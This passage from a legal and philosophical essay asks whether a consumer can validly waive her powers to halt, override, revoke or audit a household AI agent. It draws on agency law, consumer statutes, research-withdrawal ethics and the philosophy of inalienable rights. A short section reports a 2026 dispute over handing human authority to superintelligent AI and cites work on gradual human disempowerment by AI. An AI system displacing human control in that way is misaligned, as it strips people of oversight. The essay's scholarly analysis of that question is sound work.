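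According to the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, people who waive the right to legal redress may choose badly because they are rushed and distracted. They may also think they won't be harmed, and give too much weight to the near future. Joan's plan makes both of these last errors easy, because it gives her a discount every month in return for risking a loss that may never happen.

Whether the promise leaves her better off depends on how likely a serious mistake is. The promise earns her $120 over the year. Suppose the only thing that can go wrong is a mistaken $4,000 transfer that she could have stopped and can't recover. If the chance of it is 1 in 100, the promise costs her $40 on average and she comes out $80 ahead. If it is 1 in 20, the average cost is $200 and she is $80 worse off. She breaks even at 3 per cent. Lawmakers who forbid the promise on this ground assume that many users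 face a risk above 3 per cent but believe it is lower.

This reason mostly doesn't apply to a user who knows the risk and can bear the loss. But if the provider can replace the model behind the agent during the twelve months, Joan could carefully study the agent she signed up for and still know nothing about the one that runs her accounts in month nine. When she signs, the provider may not know much about it either. That is a reason to bar long waivers of the power to halt or revoke, or at least waivers that outlast a change of model.

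A further reason for making the right to audit inalienable is that it helps users notice bad bargains. A user who gives up the power to halt an agent can still see the damage and refuse to renew the contract, but if she gives up access to the record of what the agent did, she may never find out that the bargain was bad and may sign again. Keeping the right to audit therefore makes it easier to correct the mistake of giving up other powers. Whether lawmakers may overrule an adult for reasons like these is a separate dispute.

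### Who gains from a ban

Calabresi and Melamed ended their list by warning that making a right inalienable can shift wealth from some people to others. When lawmakers forbid sellers to disclaim liability for defective products, buyers injured by a defect gain at the expense of uninjured buyers, who pay more for the product. A ban on control waivers could do the same. If the provider withdrew the discount and charged everyone $30 a month, a user who would never have interrupted her agent would lose $120 a year, while one whose agent went wrong would have a power worth far more than that. The effect is largest for the powers to halt and countermand, if interruptions are what cost the provider money.

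Lawmakers may want that result without assuming that anyone chose badly, but the article warns that they may present it as something else. Its example is zoning that preserves open space, supposedly for the benefit of the poor, but makes suburban housing too expensive for them. Similarly, a provider with a large support staff might welcome a costly rule about interruptions that a smaller rival could not afford, and describe it as consumer protection.

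The grounds differ most in whether they would still apply to a careful, informed user, and the ratings below take that into account.

| Ground | Power mainly concerned | What must be true | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders and shared systems | Halt | Losses are too scattered to compensate, and the user would act sooner than the provider or system owner | Strong for agents that deal with many strangers, even if the user is careful; weak for household accounts |
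| Moral offence | Revoke | Many people object to the waiver itself, and not only to the agent | Weak |
| Personhood | Revoke | The agent handles something personal, such as correspondence | Moderate for messages, even if the user is careful; weak for money |
| Access to a remedy | Audit | The user can't get the evidence any other way | Strong, even if the user is careful |
| Binding oneself | Halt and revoke | The discount is the temptation, and the interruption is not | Moderate for users who want the protection; it favours allowing some waivers of countermanding |
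| Protection from poor choices | Halt, revoke and audit | Users underestimate the risk, or the agent changes after they sign | Strong if the facts bear it out; weak for a careful user unless the agent changes |
| Distribution | Halt and countermand | The users who gain have a better claim to the money than those who pay | Uncertain |

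## Can a person give up control of their own decisions at all?

Most of the economic reasons for banning waivers depend on facts, such as how often agents make expensive mistakes. An older philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on such facts, is that nobody can transfer certain rights because nobody can transfer what those rights protect, a person's own will. If this argument covered Joan's twelve-month promise, the promise would be void even if she had understood every word and the provider had paid her a million dollars for it.

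### Selling oneself into slavery

The usual test case is an adult who freely sells himself as a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law is right to treat such a contract as void, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." The reason to honour the contract would be respect for the seller's liberty, which the contract ends. Mill would normally leave people's choices alone because a choice is evidence of what a person finds desirable, or at least endurable. But someone who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so the fact that he stays no longer shows that he wants to.

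Mill saw that this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, but he limited it because ordinary life continually requires people to accept some restrictions. He suggested that people should have some freedom to withdraw from perhaps every contract except those about "money or money's worth". He also cited the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that promises of personal service should not be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill added that someone who has encouraged another person to rely on him has moral obligations to that person, even where the law lets him leave.

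Most of Joan's plan falls within Mill's exception for money. The exception would cover less of the plan if the agent also answered her mother's messages. Even then, she might morally owe the provider something if it had placed a bulk order relying on her promise.

### Why the will might not be transferable

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) gives a different reason. A person can sell a house because it is external to him and he can withdraw his will from it. His personality, freedom of will, ethical life and religion are not external, so he cannot transfer them. He would be trying to do so if, for example, he gave another person "full power and authority" to prescribe his actions. On this view, a slave may free himself at any time, whatever he once agreed to.

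Hegel then had to explain why a servant may take a job. He answered that a person can let someone else use his abilities for a limited time, because he then gives up only part of himself. If he sold all his time and everything he produced, he would be selling his personality. Hegel remarked that an Athenian slave perhaps had easier and more intellectual work than a servant of Hegel's own day, but was still a slave because all his activity belonged to his master. By the same reasoning, handing over all of one's decisions to an AI agent would be unacceptable even if the agent were excellent.

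The legal theorist Randy Barnett brought the argument into contract law in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986). He treats a contract as consent to a transfer of rights, so it can cover only rights that can be transferred. Suppose Adam agrees to obey Ben in everything. Adam still has a duty not to injure Carol, and his agreement with Ben can't cancel it. To fulfil that duty, he must keep control of what he does, so he cannot have given Ben complete control. Barnett concedes that brainwashing or psychosurgery might destroy Adam's control over himself, but signing a contract does not.

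Adam can still transfer money. On Barnett's account, a valid contract for personal services gives the other side a right to damages if the person doesn't perform, but no right to the performance itself. A pilot who lands safely short of his destination may have to pay damages, but a court should not make him finish the journey. Barnett's account matches the rule in *Stoll v. Stoll* on ending an agency early, and it would not protect Joan from a reasonable exit fee.

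David Ellerman, an economist and philosopher, goes further. In a chapter on modern slavery, Ellerman (2024) discusses the "happy slave" who gives genuine, informed consent. If lack of consent were the only thing wrong with slavery, this slave's contract would be acceptable. Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* sets out why it isn't, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Responsible action is part of what makes someone a person. It involves deciding what to do and being answerable for it.
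2. Nobody can transfer responsible action to someone else. A slave who does everything he is told is still deciding to obey.
3. A slavery contract gives him the legal role of a thing anyway, and the authorities count his obedience as performance of the contract.
4. The contract is therefore impossible to perform, and a legal system that enforces it relies on a fiction.

Ellerman supports the second step with the example of a hired criminal. Someone who takes money to commit a crime is still guilty of it, so the law recognises that responsibility did not pass to the person who paid. Ellerman applies the same reasoning to ordinary employment, which he calls self-rental, because he thinks a person can no more transfer her actions for an afternoon than for life. If he is right, Hegel's distinction between a servant and a slave no longer holds.

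Few people will follow him that far, and they needn't, because the argument has a gap. Joan can promise not to use a power without transferring her will to anyone, and she can still press stop. That a will can't be handed over shows that the provider cannot acquire hers, but it doesn't show that she owes nothing if she breaks her promise.

### The case for letting people bind themselves

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, took the opposite view of the slavery contract in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery or permanently commit himself never to do so, but that nobody else could make either choice for him. In his view, people may dispose of their own rights, and refusing to enforce the contract treats an adult as if he did not own his life. Ellerman regards the slavery contract as a litmus test for liberal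 theories of justice, since a theory that rests on consent alone has no obvious reason to reject it.

Other libertarians disagreed with Nozick about slavery. Murray Rothbard, in an essay in *Mises Daily*, argued that a person can transfer his shoes, house, car or money "in natural fact", but not his control over his own mind and body. Since Rothbard counts money as transferable, his argument gives little support to a user who wants to get out of a promise about her savings.

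Nozick's position has a practical argument in its favour. If Joan can withdraw her promise whenever she likes, the provider has bought only a prediction of her behaviour, which is worth less than $10 a month. Users who have often interrupted agents would lose the most, because only a binding promise could persuade a provider that they will behave differently this year. Similarly, shopkeepers are wary of selling to children on credit, and few people will make contracts with them, because the law protects children from their own contracts.

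The benefit of being able to make credible promises is a good reason to enforce limited promises but a weaker reason to enforce unlimited ones, because a person who can bind herself for a year already gets most of that benefit. It is hard to think of a useful bargain that requires her to give up every later choice.

### Leaving a medical study

Medical research offers the closest parallel in current practice. A volunteer agrees to a procedure that other people run, and she may change her mind while it is under way. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) observed in *The Right to Withdraw from Research* that virtually all national and international guidelines recognise a right to leave, and that surprisingly few writers had justified it. The common law already forbids researchers to physically keep someone in a trial, but the guidelines go further and let her leave without penalty. *Limited Inalienability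 Rules* describes this pattern.

The philosopher Terrance McConnell argues that research volunteers' right to withdraw is inalienable. He considers a right inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to justify others infringing it. A researcher therefore can't rely on a consent form signed at the start of a trial to keep a volunteer who wants to leave.

In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Eric Chwang (2008) argues the reverse, that research volunteers may sometimes waive their right to withdraw. He starts from a presumption that people can waive their rights. He thinks letting them do so is not wrongly coercive and that the general paternalistic case for stopping them fails. He then asks whether research is special because a waiver might be exploitative, because researchers have intimate access to the body, or because what they do is irreversible. He concludes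 that none of these makes the right inalienable.

Chwang also discusses a proposal by Monique Spillman and Robert Sade about people who receive animal organs in trials. These patients might catch an animal infection and pass it on, so Spillman and Sade would require them to give up the right to withdraw from lifelong monitoring. They compare this waiver to Ulysses's precommitment, though it would also protect many people outside the trial.

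Schaefer and Wertheimer defend the right to leave a trial for more practical reasons. Researchers know more than volunteers, nobody can be sure how a trial will go, and a volunteer has no good way to hedge against a bad outcome. The right also protects her from unwelcome invasions of her body and helps the public trust research. They add that she may have a right to leave even when leaving is morally wrong, for instance because it wastes other volunteers' efforts.

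The reasons about knowledge, uncertainty and hedging also apply to Joan, especially if the provider can change the model during the year. The reason about the body, which is probably the one that makes people most reluctant to hold a volunteer to her promise, doesn't apply to Joan. None of these reasons depends on a person being unable to transfer her will. Even where the right to leave is best established, its defenders can rely on risk and information, which vary from case to case.

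The right to withdraw has limits too. *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (Capell, Wynia and co-authors, 2021) argues that researchers may make passive follow-up mandatory if they tell participants in advance. In passive follow-up, researchers might check a participant's medical records without asking anything more of her. Similarly, if Joan dismissed an agent, its provider could keep the log of its past payments but not use the log to make new ones.

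Sometimes a person withdraws consent when little can still be undone. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) considers cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely, send around the world and turn into other products. A donor who changes her mind after that faces much the same difficulty as a user who halts an agent that has already emailed 5,000 strangers.

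### How much would a user have to hand over?

All four control powers are powers over software. Joan's accounts are external to her in Hegel's sense, so she does not give up her will by letting an agent buy a washing machine. A passenger on a ten-hour flight also can't leave partway through, and we don't consider her enslaved. For the comparison with slavery to work, a user would have to give up much more than Joan does.

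Breadth matters because it determines what she can still decide for herself. If the agent controls one of her three accounts, she can ignore its plans and live on the other two. If it controls all her money, she may be unable to move house or hire a lawyer without its cooperation. A person who can't spend any of her money has few decisions left to make, even if money is external, as Hegel and Rothbard say. An agent that also chose which jobs she applied for and which friends she answered would control much of what Hegel called the range of her activity.

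Mill's argument explains why duration matters. Each month that Joan could dismiss the agent but doesn't is new evidence that it suits her. If she promises to keep it for one year or ten, there is no such evidence for that whole period. No philosophical argument establishes exactly when a promise becomes too long, so a legislature would have to choose a limit.

A decision can be irreversible without resembling slavery. Joan can give her house away for ever, or have the agent make a final sale on her instructions, and nobody would call either one slavery. The comparison starts to hold when she cannot take back authority over future decisions, for example because the provider has the only passwords. It therefore applies mainly to giving up the power to revoke the agent's authority, and also to giving up the power to halt the agent if it never pauses.

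None of these features is enough alone, so the judgments below combine all three. An irrevocable trust holding $4,000 is permanent but narrow. A hospital patient may let her sister manage everything, but the patient can take back control when she recovers.

| What the user agrees not to interrupt | What she keeps | Is it like selling oneself? |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery orders for a month | Almost every decision | No |
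| Bills, shopping and savings for twelve months, as in Joan's promise | Her income, her work, her relationships and the right to leave after a year | No |
| All her money for ten years | Decisions that cost nothing | Arguably |
| All her money, job applications and messages for ten years | Little that the agent can't obstruct | Mostly |
| Everything, for life, with no way to recover the passwords | Her thoughts and what she can do without money or accounts | Yes, as nearly as software allows |

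Ellerman's argument might still apply to Joan's promise in another way. He objects to treating a slave, who makes decisions, as a thing that doesn't. Joan would be in the reverse position, because she would not be allowed to stop the agent, yet her bank would treat its transfers as if she had made them. In both cases, legal responsibility doesn't match actual control. This mismatch exists from the first day of the promise, so a time limit wouldn't remove it.

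The promise could survive that objection if the provider took responsibility for whatever the agent did while Joan couldn't stop it. The provider could also reply that Joan made a responsible decision when she signed, and that people often answer for later events they can't control, as when someone guarantees a friend's rent. *Translatio versus Concessio* (2012), a presentation of Ellerman's theory, separates contracts that alienate a right from contracts that delegate it, and finds this distinction in historical debates about whether a people gives its power to a ruler or only lends it.

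### Handing decisions to AI

That older debate returned in November 2026, with AI in place of the ruler. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. In this view, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in safety-critical cases. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover. Anthropic responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains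 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the handover of government "a terrible idea". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he thought more autonomy was clearly desirable for many tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but said some uses might need limits.

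Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing still reasonably suggests he supports a handover.

Amodei's distinction helps with Joan's case but doesn't settle it. Her agent does more than complete a single task, because it chooses her tasks for a year, but it governs only her household affairs. Someone could also oppose any handover of government to AI and still enforce Joan's promise, because a government would bind people who had never agreed, including people not yet born, while Joan mainly binds herself.

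Many small delegations could nevertheless have a large effect together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push people to replace human decisions with AI in work, government and culture, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence that nobody planned. Non-waivable control powers would do little to prevent that loss, because users could keep all of these powers but fall too far behind competitors if they used them.

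## Does agency law already let a principal revoke despite a promise not to?

English and American courts held more than two centuries ago that a person can dismiss an agent she has promised to keep, though she may have to pay damages. If that rule covers Joan's household AI agent, part of her twelve-month promise is already unenforceable.

### What ends and what survives

The American Law Institute's rule on revocation, section 3.10(1) of its Restatement, is mandatory. Joan can therefore revoke the agent's authority even though she took $10 a month for promising not to and the contract calls that authority irrevocable. Her revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. An agent can also renounce its authority despite promising to stay.

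English law is much the same. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016), Lord Sumption traced the rule to a 1797 case in which the judge called powers of attorney (written grants of authority to act for someone) "revocable from their nature". California has put the rule for these powers in a statute, *Probate Code section 4153*. The principal can revoke the agent's authority just by telling the agent, and the document that created the power cannot limit that right.

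The provider keeps its claim for breach of contract. Suppose it spends $12 a month serving Joan and she leaves after four months. It loses eight monthly payments of $20 but saves $12 a month, so its lost profit is $64. It might also claim the commissions that shops would have paid it. But an agent must not take such benefits from outsiders without the principal's informed consent, so a provider that hid the commissions would have trouble recovering them.

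Joan could lose more to the shops, which may still rely on what the Restatement calls the agent's apparent authority. They must reasonably believe that the agent still acts for her, and that belief must be traceable to something she said or did. A shop where she opened an account for the agent in January could easily show this, but a furniture dealer with only the agent's word would have a weaker case. California's *Civil Code § 2356* is harder on principals, because a good-faith transaction binds the principal if the other party did not actually know of the revocation. A Californian might therefore owe $64 to the provider and $900 to a shop for a washing machine she no longer wanted. To avoid the shop's bill, she would have to warn every shop the agent deals with, and she might need the agent's own records to identify them.

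The rule about revoking probably extends to countermanding. An agent has actual authority only for what it reasonably believes the principal wants when it acts, so if Joan messages her agent "don't buy the washing machine", it loses its authority for that purchase. Halting the agent removes its authority for every purchase until she restarts it. Auditing has less protection, because an agent must normally keep accounts and show them to the principal, but under the Restatement the two can agree otherwise.

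### Today's wishes and last January's

DeMott justifies the rule on the ground that an agent represents the principal's present wishes. When a human agent signs an order for Joan, the law treats it much as if she had signed it herself, so it matters whether she wants the goods now. If her wishes in January prevailed over her wishes in April, the agent would be committing her in April to things she no longer wanted.

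A story in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this harder to accept. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as her husband.

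If the wife were simply his agent, with a power to hand over the land when it came to him, the older man could revoke her authority under agency law. She couldn't reply that she was acting for the person he used to be. But many people would feel that she had let the young man down. The law gives him no way to appoint an agent who will hold him to his plan, just as it gives a user no way to appoint software that will keep her away from her savings. DeMott's argument also looks a little circular from the young man's point of view, because it starts from the idea that an agent serves the principal's present wishes, and he wanted someone who would resist them.

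Once he inherits, the nobleman can instead give the land away immediately or transfer it to trustees, who would own it and need not take his orders. Joan can lock her $4,000 in a fixed-term account. Either of them would be giving up the property as well as control over it, which gives them good reason to think carefully before signing. Under an irrevocable agency, by contrast, Joan would still own everything and pay for every mistake, but would have no say. The law's refusal to allow that seems sensible for savings, where she has alternatives. It is a greater loss for someone who wants help sticking to a household budget, because future spending decisions can't be placed in a trust.

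### When a principal cannot take the power back

The main exception to the rule protects lenders. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1823, Hunt had lent Rousmanier money and wanted security over Rousmanier's interest in two ships. On a lawyer's advice, they decided against a mortgage, and Rousmanier instead gave Hunt a power of attorney to sell that interest. Rousmanier died before paying off the debt.

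Chief Justice John Marshall held that Rousmanier could not have revoked the power while he was alive, because he had given it as security for the loan. But the power ended when he died. It would have survived him only if it had been joined to an interest "in the thing itself", meaning the ships, and Hunt owned no part of them. Hunt could only sell them in Rousmanier's name, and Marshall thought it absurd for anyone to sign a bill of sale on behalf of a dead man.

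In discussing powers that secure a debt or some other valuable act, Marshall wrote that if a person "binds himself for a consideration" not to change his mind, the law will not let him change it. This might encourage an AI provider, because Joan's discount is a consideration, the legal term for what one side gives in return for a promise. But later authorities have kept the exception to roughly the kinds of powers Marshall was discussing. The California Supreme Court required "a specific, present and coexisting interest" in the subject of the agency.

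The Restatement calls such an authority a power given as security. It must protect the holder's title to something or secure a duty separate from those a principal owes an agent as part of the agency. The simplest version of Joan's promise does not meet this condition. Her supposed duty to leave the agent alone is part of the agency, so the provider cannot treat the agent's authority as security for it. The Restatement protects lenders more than Marshall did in one respect, because the power survives the borrower's death if the debt does.

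The *Angove's* case shows that a provider's fees would give it little protection against revocation. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine in Britain through an agent, D&D, which collected the price from customers and deducted its commission. D&D became insolvent in April 2012, when two retailers still owed A$874,928.81. Angove's ended D&D's authority two days later and said it would collect the money itself. D&D's liquidators argued that the authority had to continue so that D&D could recover its commission.

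The court rejected this. Lord Sumption said that authority is irrevocable only if the parties agree that it is and intend it to secure a financial interest of the agent. An agent's wish to keep earning commission is not enough. A debt for commission already earned might be enough if the parties clearly meant the authority to secure it, but Angove's and D&D did not. Lord Sumption thought it improbable that they would have, because protecting D&D's 5 per cent commission would have left Angove's to claim the remaining 95 per cent as one of D&D's unsecured creditors.

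Joan's provider wants to keep receiving her $20 a month, and perhaps commissions from shops. Neither interest would make the agent's authority irrevocable, because both are in future earnings. If the provider had lent Joan money, she probably couldn't withdraw its permission to collect repayments until she had paid off the loan.

A provider might also lend every new user $100 and declare that all of the agent's authority is security for the loan. A court should reject this, because the power to order detergent does not secure a loan. Joan could also end the arrangement by repaying the $100. The case is harder if the agent pays for everything on the provider's credit and recovers the money later. Lord Sumption accepted that an agent can act for the principal and for itself at the same time, as a grain dealer does when he sells a farmer's grain and lends the farmer money against it. On that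 basis, a provider could keep its power to collect what Joan owed, but it would need a much stronger argument to keep spending her money after she had told it to stop.

English courts have also enforced some irrevocable authorities that do not fit this test. For example, a successful bidder at a land auction cannot withdraw the auctioneer's authority to sign the sale document for him. Lord Sumption called such results convenient and did not disturb them. A provider might argue by analogy that Joan cannot withdraw her agent's authority between a winning bid and the paperwork, but that would bind her for minutes rather than a year.

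Irrevocable proxies are narrower still. A proxy lets someone vote another person's shares, and it is irrevocable only if it complies with the relevant legislation. This could matter if an AI agent voted Joan's shares as part of a loan or takeover, but it doesn't apply to an agent that shops for her.

A principal can revoke even a durable power of attorney while she is competent, and in California the document cannot take that right away. Durable powers look more promising for a provider partly because they sound permanent, but "durable" means only that the agent's authority continues if the principal loses mental capacity. Ordinarily, that authority ends once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable.

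If Joan had given a durable power that covered her AI agent and then developed dementia, the agent could run for years after she had lost the ability to dismiss it. California lets her legal representative revoke the power with a court's approval, but someone would first have to notice the problem. DeMott's justification also fails here, since Joan may have no settled present wishes and the law follows her earlier ones. A durable power therefore can't hold a user to her promise while she is competent, but it could leave her agent running unsupervised once she no longer is.

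### Clients who can leave more cheaply

Ordinarily, a principal can revoke an agent's authority despite promising not to, but she must pay damages for breaking the promise. American law limits what she must pay when the agent is a lawyer or an adviser who runs an investment fund.

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must withdraw when the client dismisses him. The client needs no reason but has to pay for his services. In *Fracasse v. Brent* (1972), a dismissed lawyer wanted the percentage of his client's compensation that their contract promised. The California Supreme Court limited him to the reasonable value of the work he had done, and only if the client eventually won something. The court reasoned that a client who had to pay the full fee might have to keep a lawyer she no longer trusted. A judge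 can still order a dismissed lawyer to stay on, for example if the trial is about to start.

A client's control over settlement is closer to countermanding. The Model Rules require a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle, even if he is sure that a jury would award more and his fee depends on the result. The client may let him handle the negotiations, but she can take the decision back even if she agreed by contract not to.

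Congress went further for investment funds, which pool the money of many savers and usually hire an outside company, the adviser, to choose their investments. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the adviser's contract must allow the fund's board or its shareholders to end it at any time "without the payment of any penalty". After the first two years, the contract continues only if the board or the shareholders approve it annually. It ends automatically if the adviser assigns it to another company. A separate section of the Code voids waivers of these requirements.

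In a 1987 letter, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied a similar idea to advisers' clients more generally, saying that an adviser may breach its duty to a client if its fees penalise her for leaving. If AI providers owed their users the same duty, it would rule out most of the exit fees they might want to charge.

Suppose Joan leaves after four months. Under the ordinary rule, she would owe the $64 in lost profit. If she were a client dismissing a lawyer, she would owe the reasonable value of the work. If the undiscounted $30 a month is a fair price, that value is $120. She has already paid $80, so she would owe $40. Under the rule for funds, she would owe nothing more.

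The fund rule, however, lets the contract require up to sixty days' notice, so it does not provide a power to halt. That notice period would be useless to a user whose savings are due to be moved within days. A similar rule would suit her better as a way to end her subscription, combined with an immediate power to stop the agent.

The reasons for these stricter rules apply to some AI agents and not others. A client has to trust her lawyer with matters she often can't judge for herself, and a fund's savers are too scattered to bargain with the adviser. A user whose agent can move all her money is in a similar position, particularly if she can't tell from its records whether it is doing a good job. The case for them is much weaker for an agent that buys groceries. The rule that an adviser's contract ends on assignment would also be useful for AI agents of any kind, because a user who chose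 one provider may not want to give her passwords to the company that buys it.

### Is anybody Joan's agent?

All these rules assume a principal and an agent, but Joan may not have an agent in the legal sense. An agency exists only if both parties agree that the agent will act for the principal and under her control. As *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, software does not agree to anything. Desai and Riedl add that agency law disciplines agents by making them liable for misconduct, which has no effect on a program because it cannot fear a lawsuit.

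Desai and Riedl also warn against solving the problem by treating the software as a legal person. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, but Desai and Riedl expect other companies to try it, because an agent with its own legal personality could take the blame instead of its maker. Joan could then easily dismiss the program, but she would gain nothing by suing it.

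The provider is a better candidate for the agent. It is a legal person, it can agree to act for Joan, and its software would be its tool for doing the work. If a court accepted this, section 3.10 would apply and Joan could revoke the provider's authority in the fourth month. The provider's terms may deny that it is anyone's agent, as OpenAI's business agreement does, but under the Restatement the parties' label is not decisive. A court would look at whether the provider had in fact agreed to act for Joan and under her control.

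According to a Restatement comment that Desai and Riedl quote, the principal's right of control presupposes that throughout the relationship she can assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end its authority. These abilities nearly match the four control powers. But they are part of the definition of agency, so a provider could argue that a user who has signed away all four powers never had an agent, and that the rule on revocation therefore does not protect her. This argument would be stronger the more powers she waived. A court could reject it by asking whether Joan was meant to be in charge when the agent started, and refusing to let a clause in the same contract change the answer, but no settled rule requires this.

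The provider might instead be only a supplier of tools. A company that sells spreadsheets is not its customers' agent, and Desai and Riedl regard AI agents as tools that a company will often offer as a service under its own terms. Joan's promise would then be an ordinary term in a software contract. A court could still refuse to make her keep the software running and leave the provider to claim damages, but she would be relying on the court's reluctance to order performance, not on a rule that overrides the contract. The AI agent's purchases might bind her even if the provider is not her agent, because American electronic transactions statutes allow a program to form contracts for the person using it.

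Lord Sumption explained the revocation rule by saying that acting for someone is a confidential relationship that requires loyalty, and that courts don't force people to continue such relationships. A spreadsheet supplier has no such relationship with its customers, but a company whose software reads Joan's bank balance, chooses where she shops and spends her money looks much more like someone she has to trust, whatever its contract calls it. That is a reason to extend the rule to the company by analogy, even if a strict reading of the definition would leave it out.

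Later writers disagree about how much of agency law to keep. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews several proposals. Some writers would modify the doctrine to fit AI agents. Lior would hold principals strictly liable for harm, and accepts that an agent might have several principals, including its developer and the company that deploys it. Others would treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but not legal personhood. Having several principals would complicate revocation, because Joan might dismiss an agent that still answered to its developer. The review also notes that this literature relies heavily on the common law and neglects other legal systems, so its conclusions may not apply to a user in France or Japan, for example.

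*Acting with AI* (2026) instead compares the AI agent to an independent contractor. In its example, an agent asked to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The user is liable if he controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. Otherwise the developer or the company that deployed the agent may have to pay, especially if it set no spending limit and asked for no confirmation. The proposal covers liability for harm, not revocation, but it could make waivers less attractive to providers, because a provider that had bought a user's promise not to interrupt would find it harder to show that she controlled what the agent did. The provider could answer that she had knowingly approved a year without interruptions, and a court would have to decide whether approving the plan meant approving each purchase.

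Desai and Riedl trust engineering more than any of these doctrines. A human agent whom Joan has dismissed can keep telling shops that he works for her. Software, however, usually needs a password or digital key to place an order, and a shop can check whether the key is still valid. If shops checked the key for every order, they would learn of a revocation at once and could no longer reasonably believe that the agent had authority, so Joan would not have to go through the slow process of warning each shop.

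But a valid key does not settle who is responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent to act, but not under whose legal authority it acted or whether that person validly granted that authority. They propose a public register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. This would at least tell Joan whom to notify, which matters because a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice. Pressing a stop button in the provider's app should count as notice. Typing "stop" to the software is less certain to count if nobody at the company sees the message, although the company chose to take instructions that way.

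Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible company director could not approve an AI agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority, because published incidents have made the danger foreseeable. If they are right, a director who agreed not to interrupt an agent for a year might breach their duty to the company, even if the promise was valid.

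## What does consumer law show about rights that cannot be waived?

Agency law lets a user revoke an agent's authority only if she has an agent in the legal sense, whereas consumer law protects her because she is a consumer, whatever the provider calls itself. Legislatures have barred consumers from waiving several rights, some of which resemble a power to halt, override or audit an AI agent.

### Undoing a mistake made with a machine

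The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that gives electronic contracts the same force as paper ones. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted it. Under Section 10, as it appears in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, an individual can avoid the effect of an error she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so an ordinary online checkout counts.

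Once the individual learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side that she did not mean to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what she received. She loses the right if she has already benefited from what she received. The *Maine Revised Statutes* include the usual final line that this right "may not be varied by agreement".

Suppose Joan types 11 instead of 1 when she orders a washing machine, and the shop's website takes the order without showing her a confirmation screen. She can get out of the order regardless of the shop's terms. If the website had shown her a confirmation screen, she would not have this right. One reason the drafters' comments give for making the rule mandatory is that a shop that dislikes the rule can satisfy it by adding safeguards, so the shop doesn't need a waiver. A similar argument could apply to AI agents where providers can cheaply design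 their products to meet a mandatory rule.

But section 10 would not cover most mistakes that AI agents make. If Joan asks for one machine and her agent orders eleven, she has made no error, and the faulty program was acting for her. If she mistypes the number in her provider's app, she could argue that the app is the provider's electronic agent. That might release her from the instruction she gave the provider, but the shop could still hold her to the order. Section 10 also gives her no way to stop the next transaction, because it only undoes one that has already been made.

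### Stopping a payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gives consumers a right much closer to halting an AI agent. The right applies to preauthorised transfers, which a consumer authorises in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. She can stop one by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. She can do this by telephone, though the bank may require written confirmation within fourteen days. A bank that ignores a proper instruction is generally liable for her losses.

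A separate section of the Act bars any agreement from waiving the rights the Act confers, except to settle a dispute. A consumer can accept $200 to drop a complaint about last month's payment, but she can't give up her right to stop next year's payments.

Congress passed the Act because existing law did not make clear who was responsible for what in electronic transfers. Its main objective was to give individual consumers rights. People could already tell a bank not to pay a cheque, and the right to stop a transfer lets them keep a similar power after they hand the task of paying to a machine. Joan would want roughly the same from a right to halt.

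The stop instruction also goes to the bank, which holds the money, so it works even if the company collecting the payment refuses to cooperate. Stopping the payment does not cancel the underlying debt, so a gym can still sue for unpaid fees, just as a principal who dismisses an agent early may have to pay damages.

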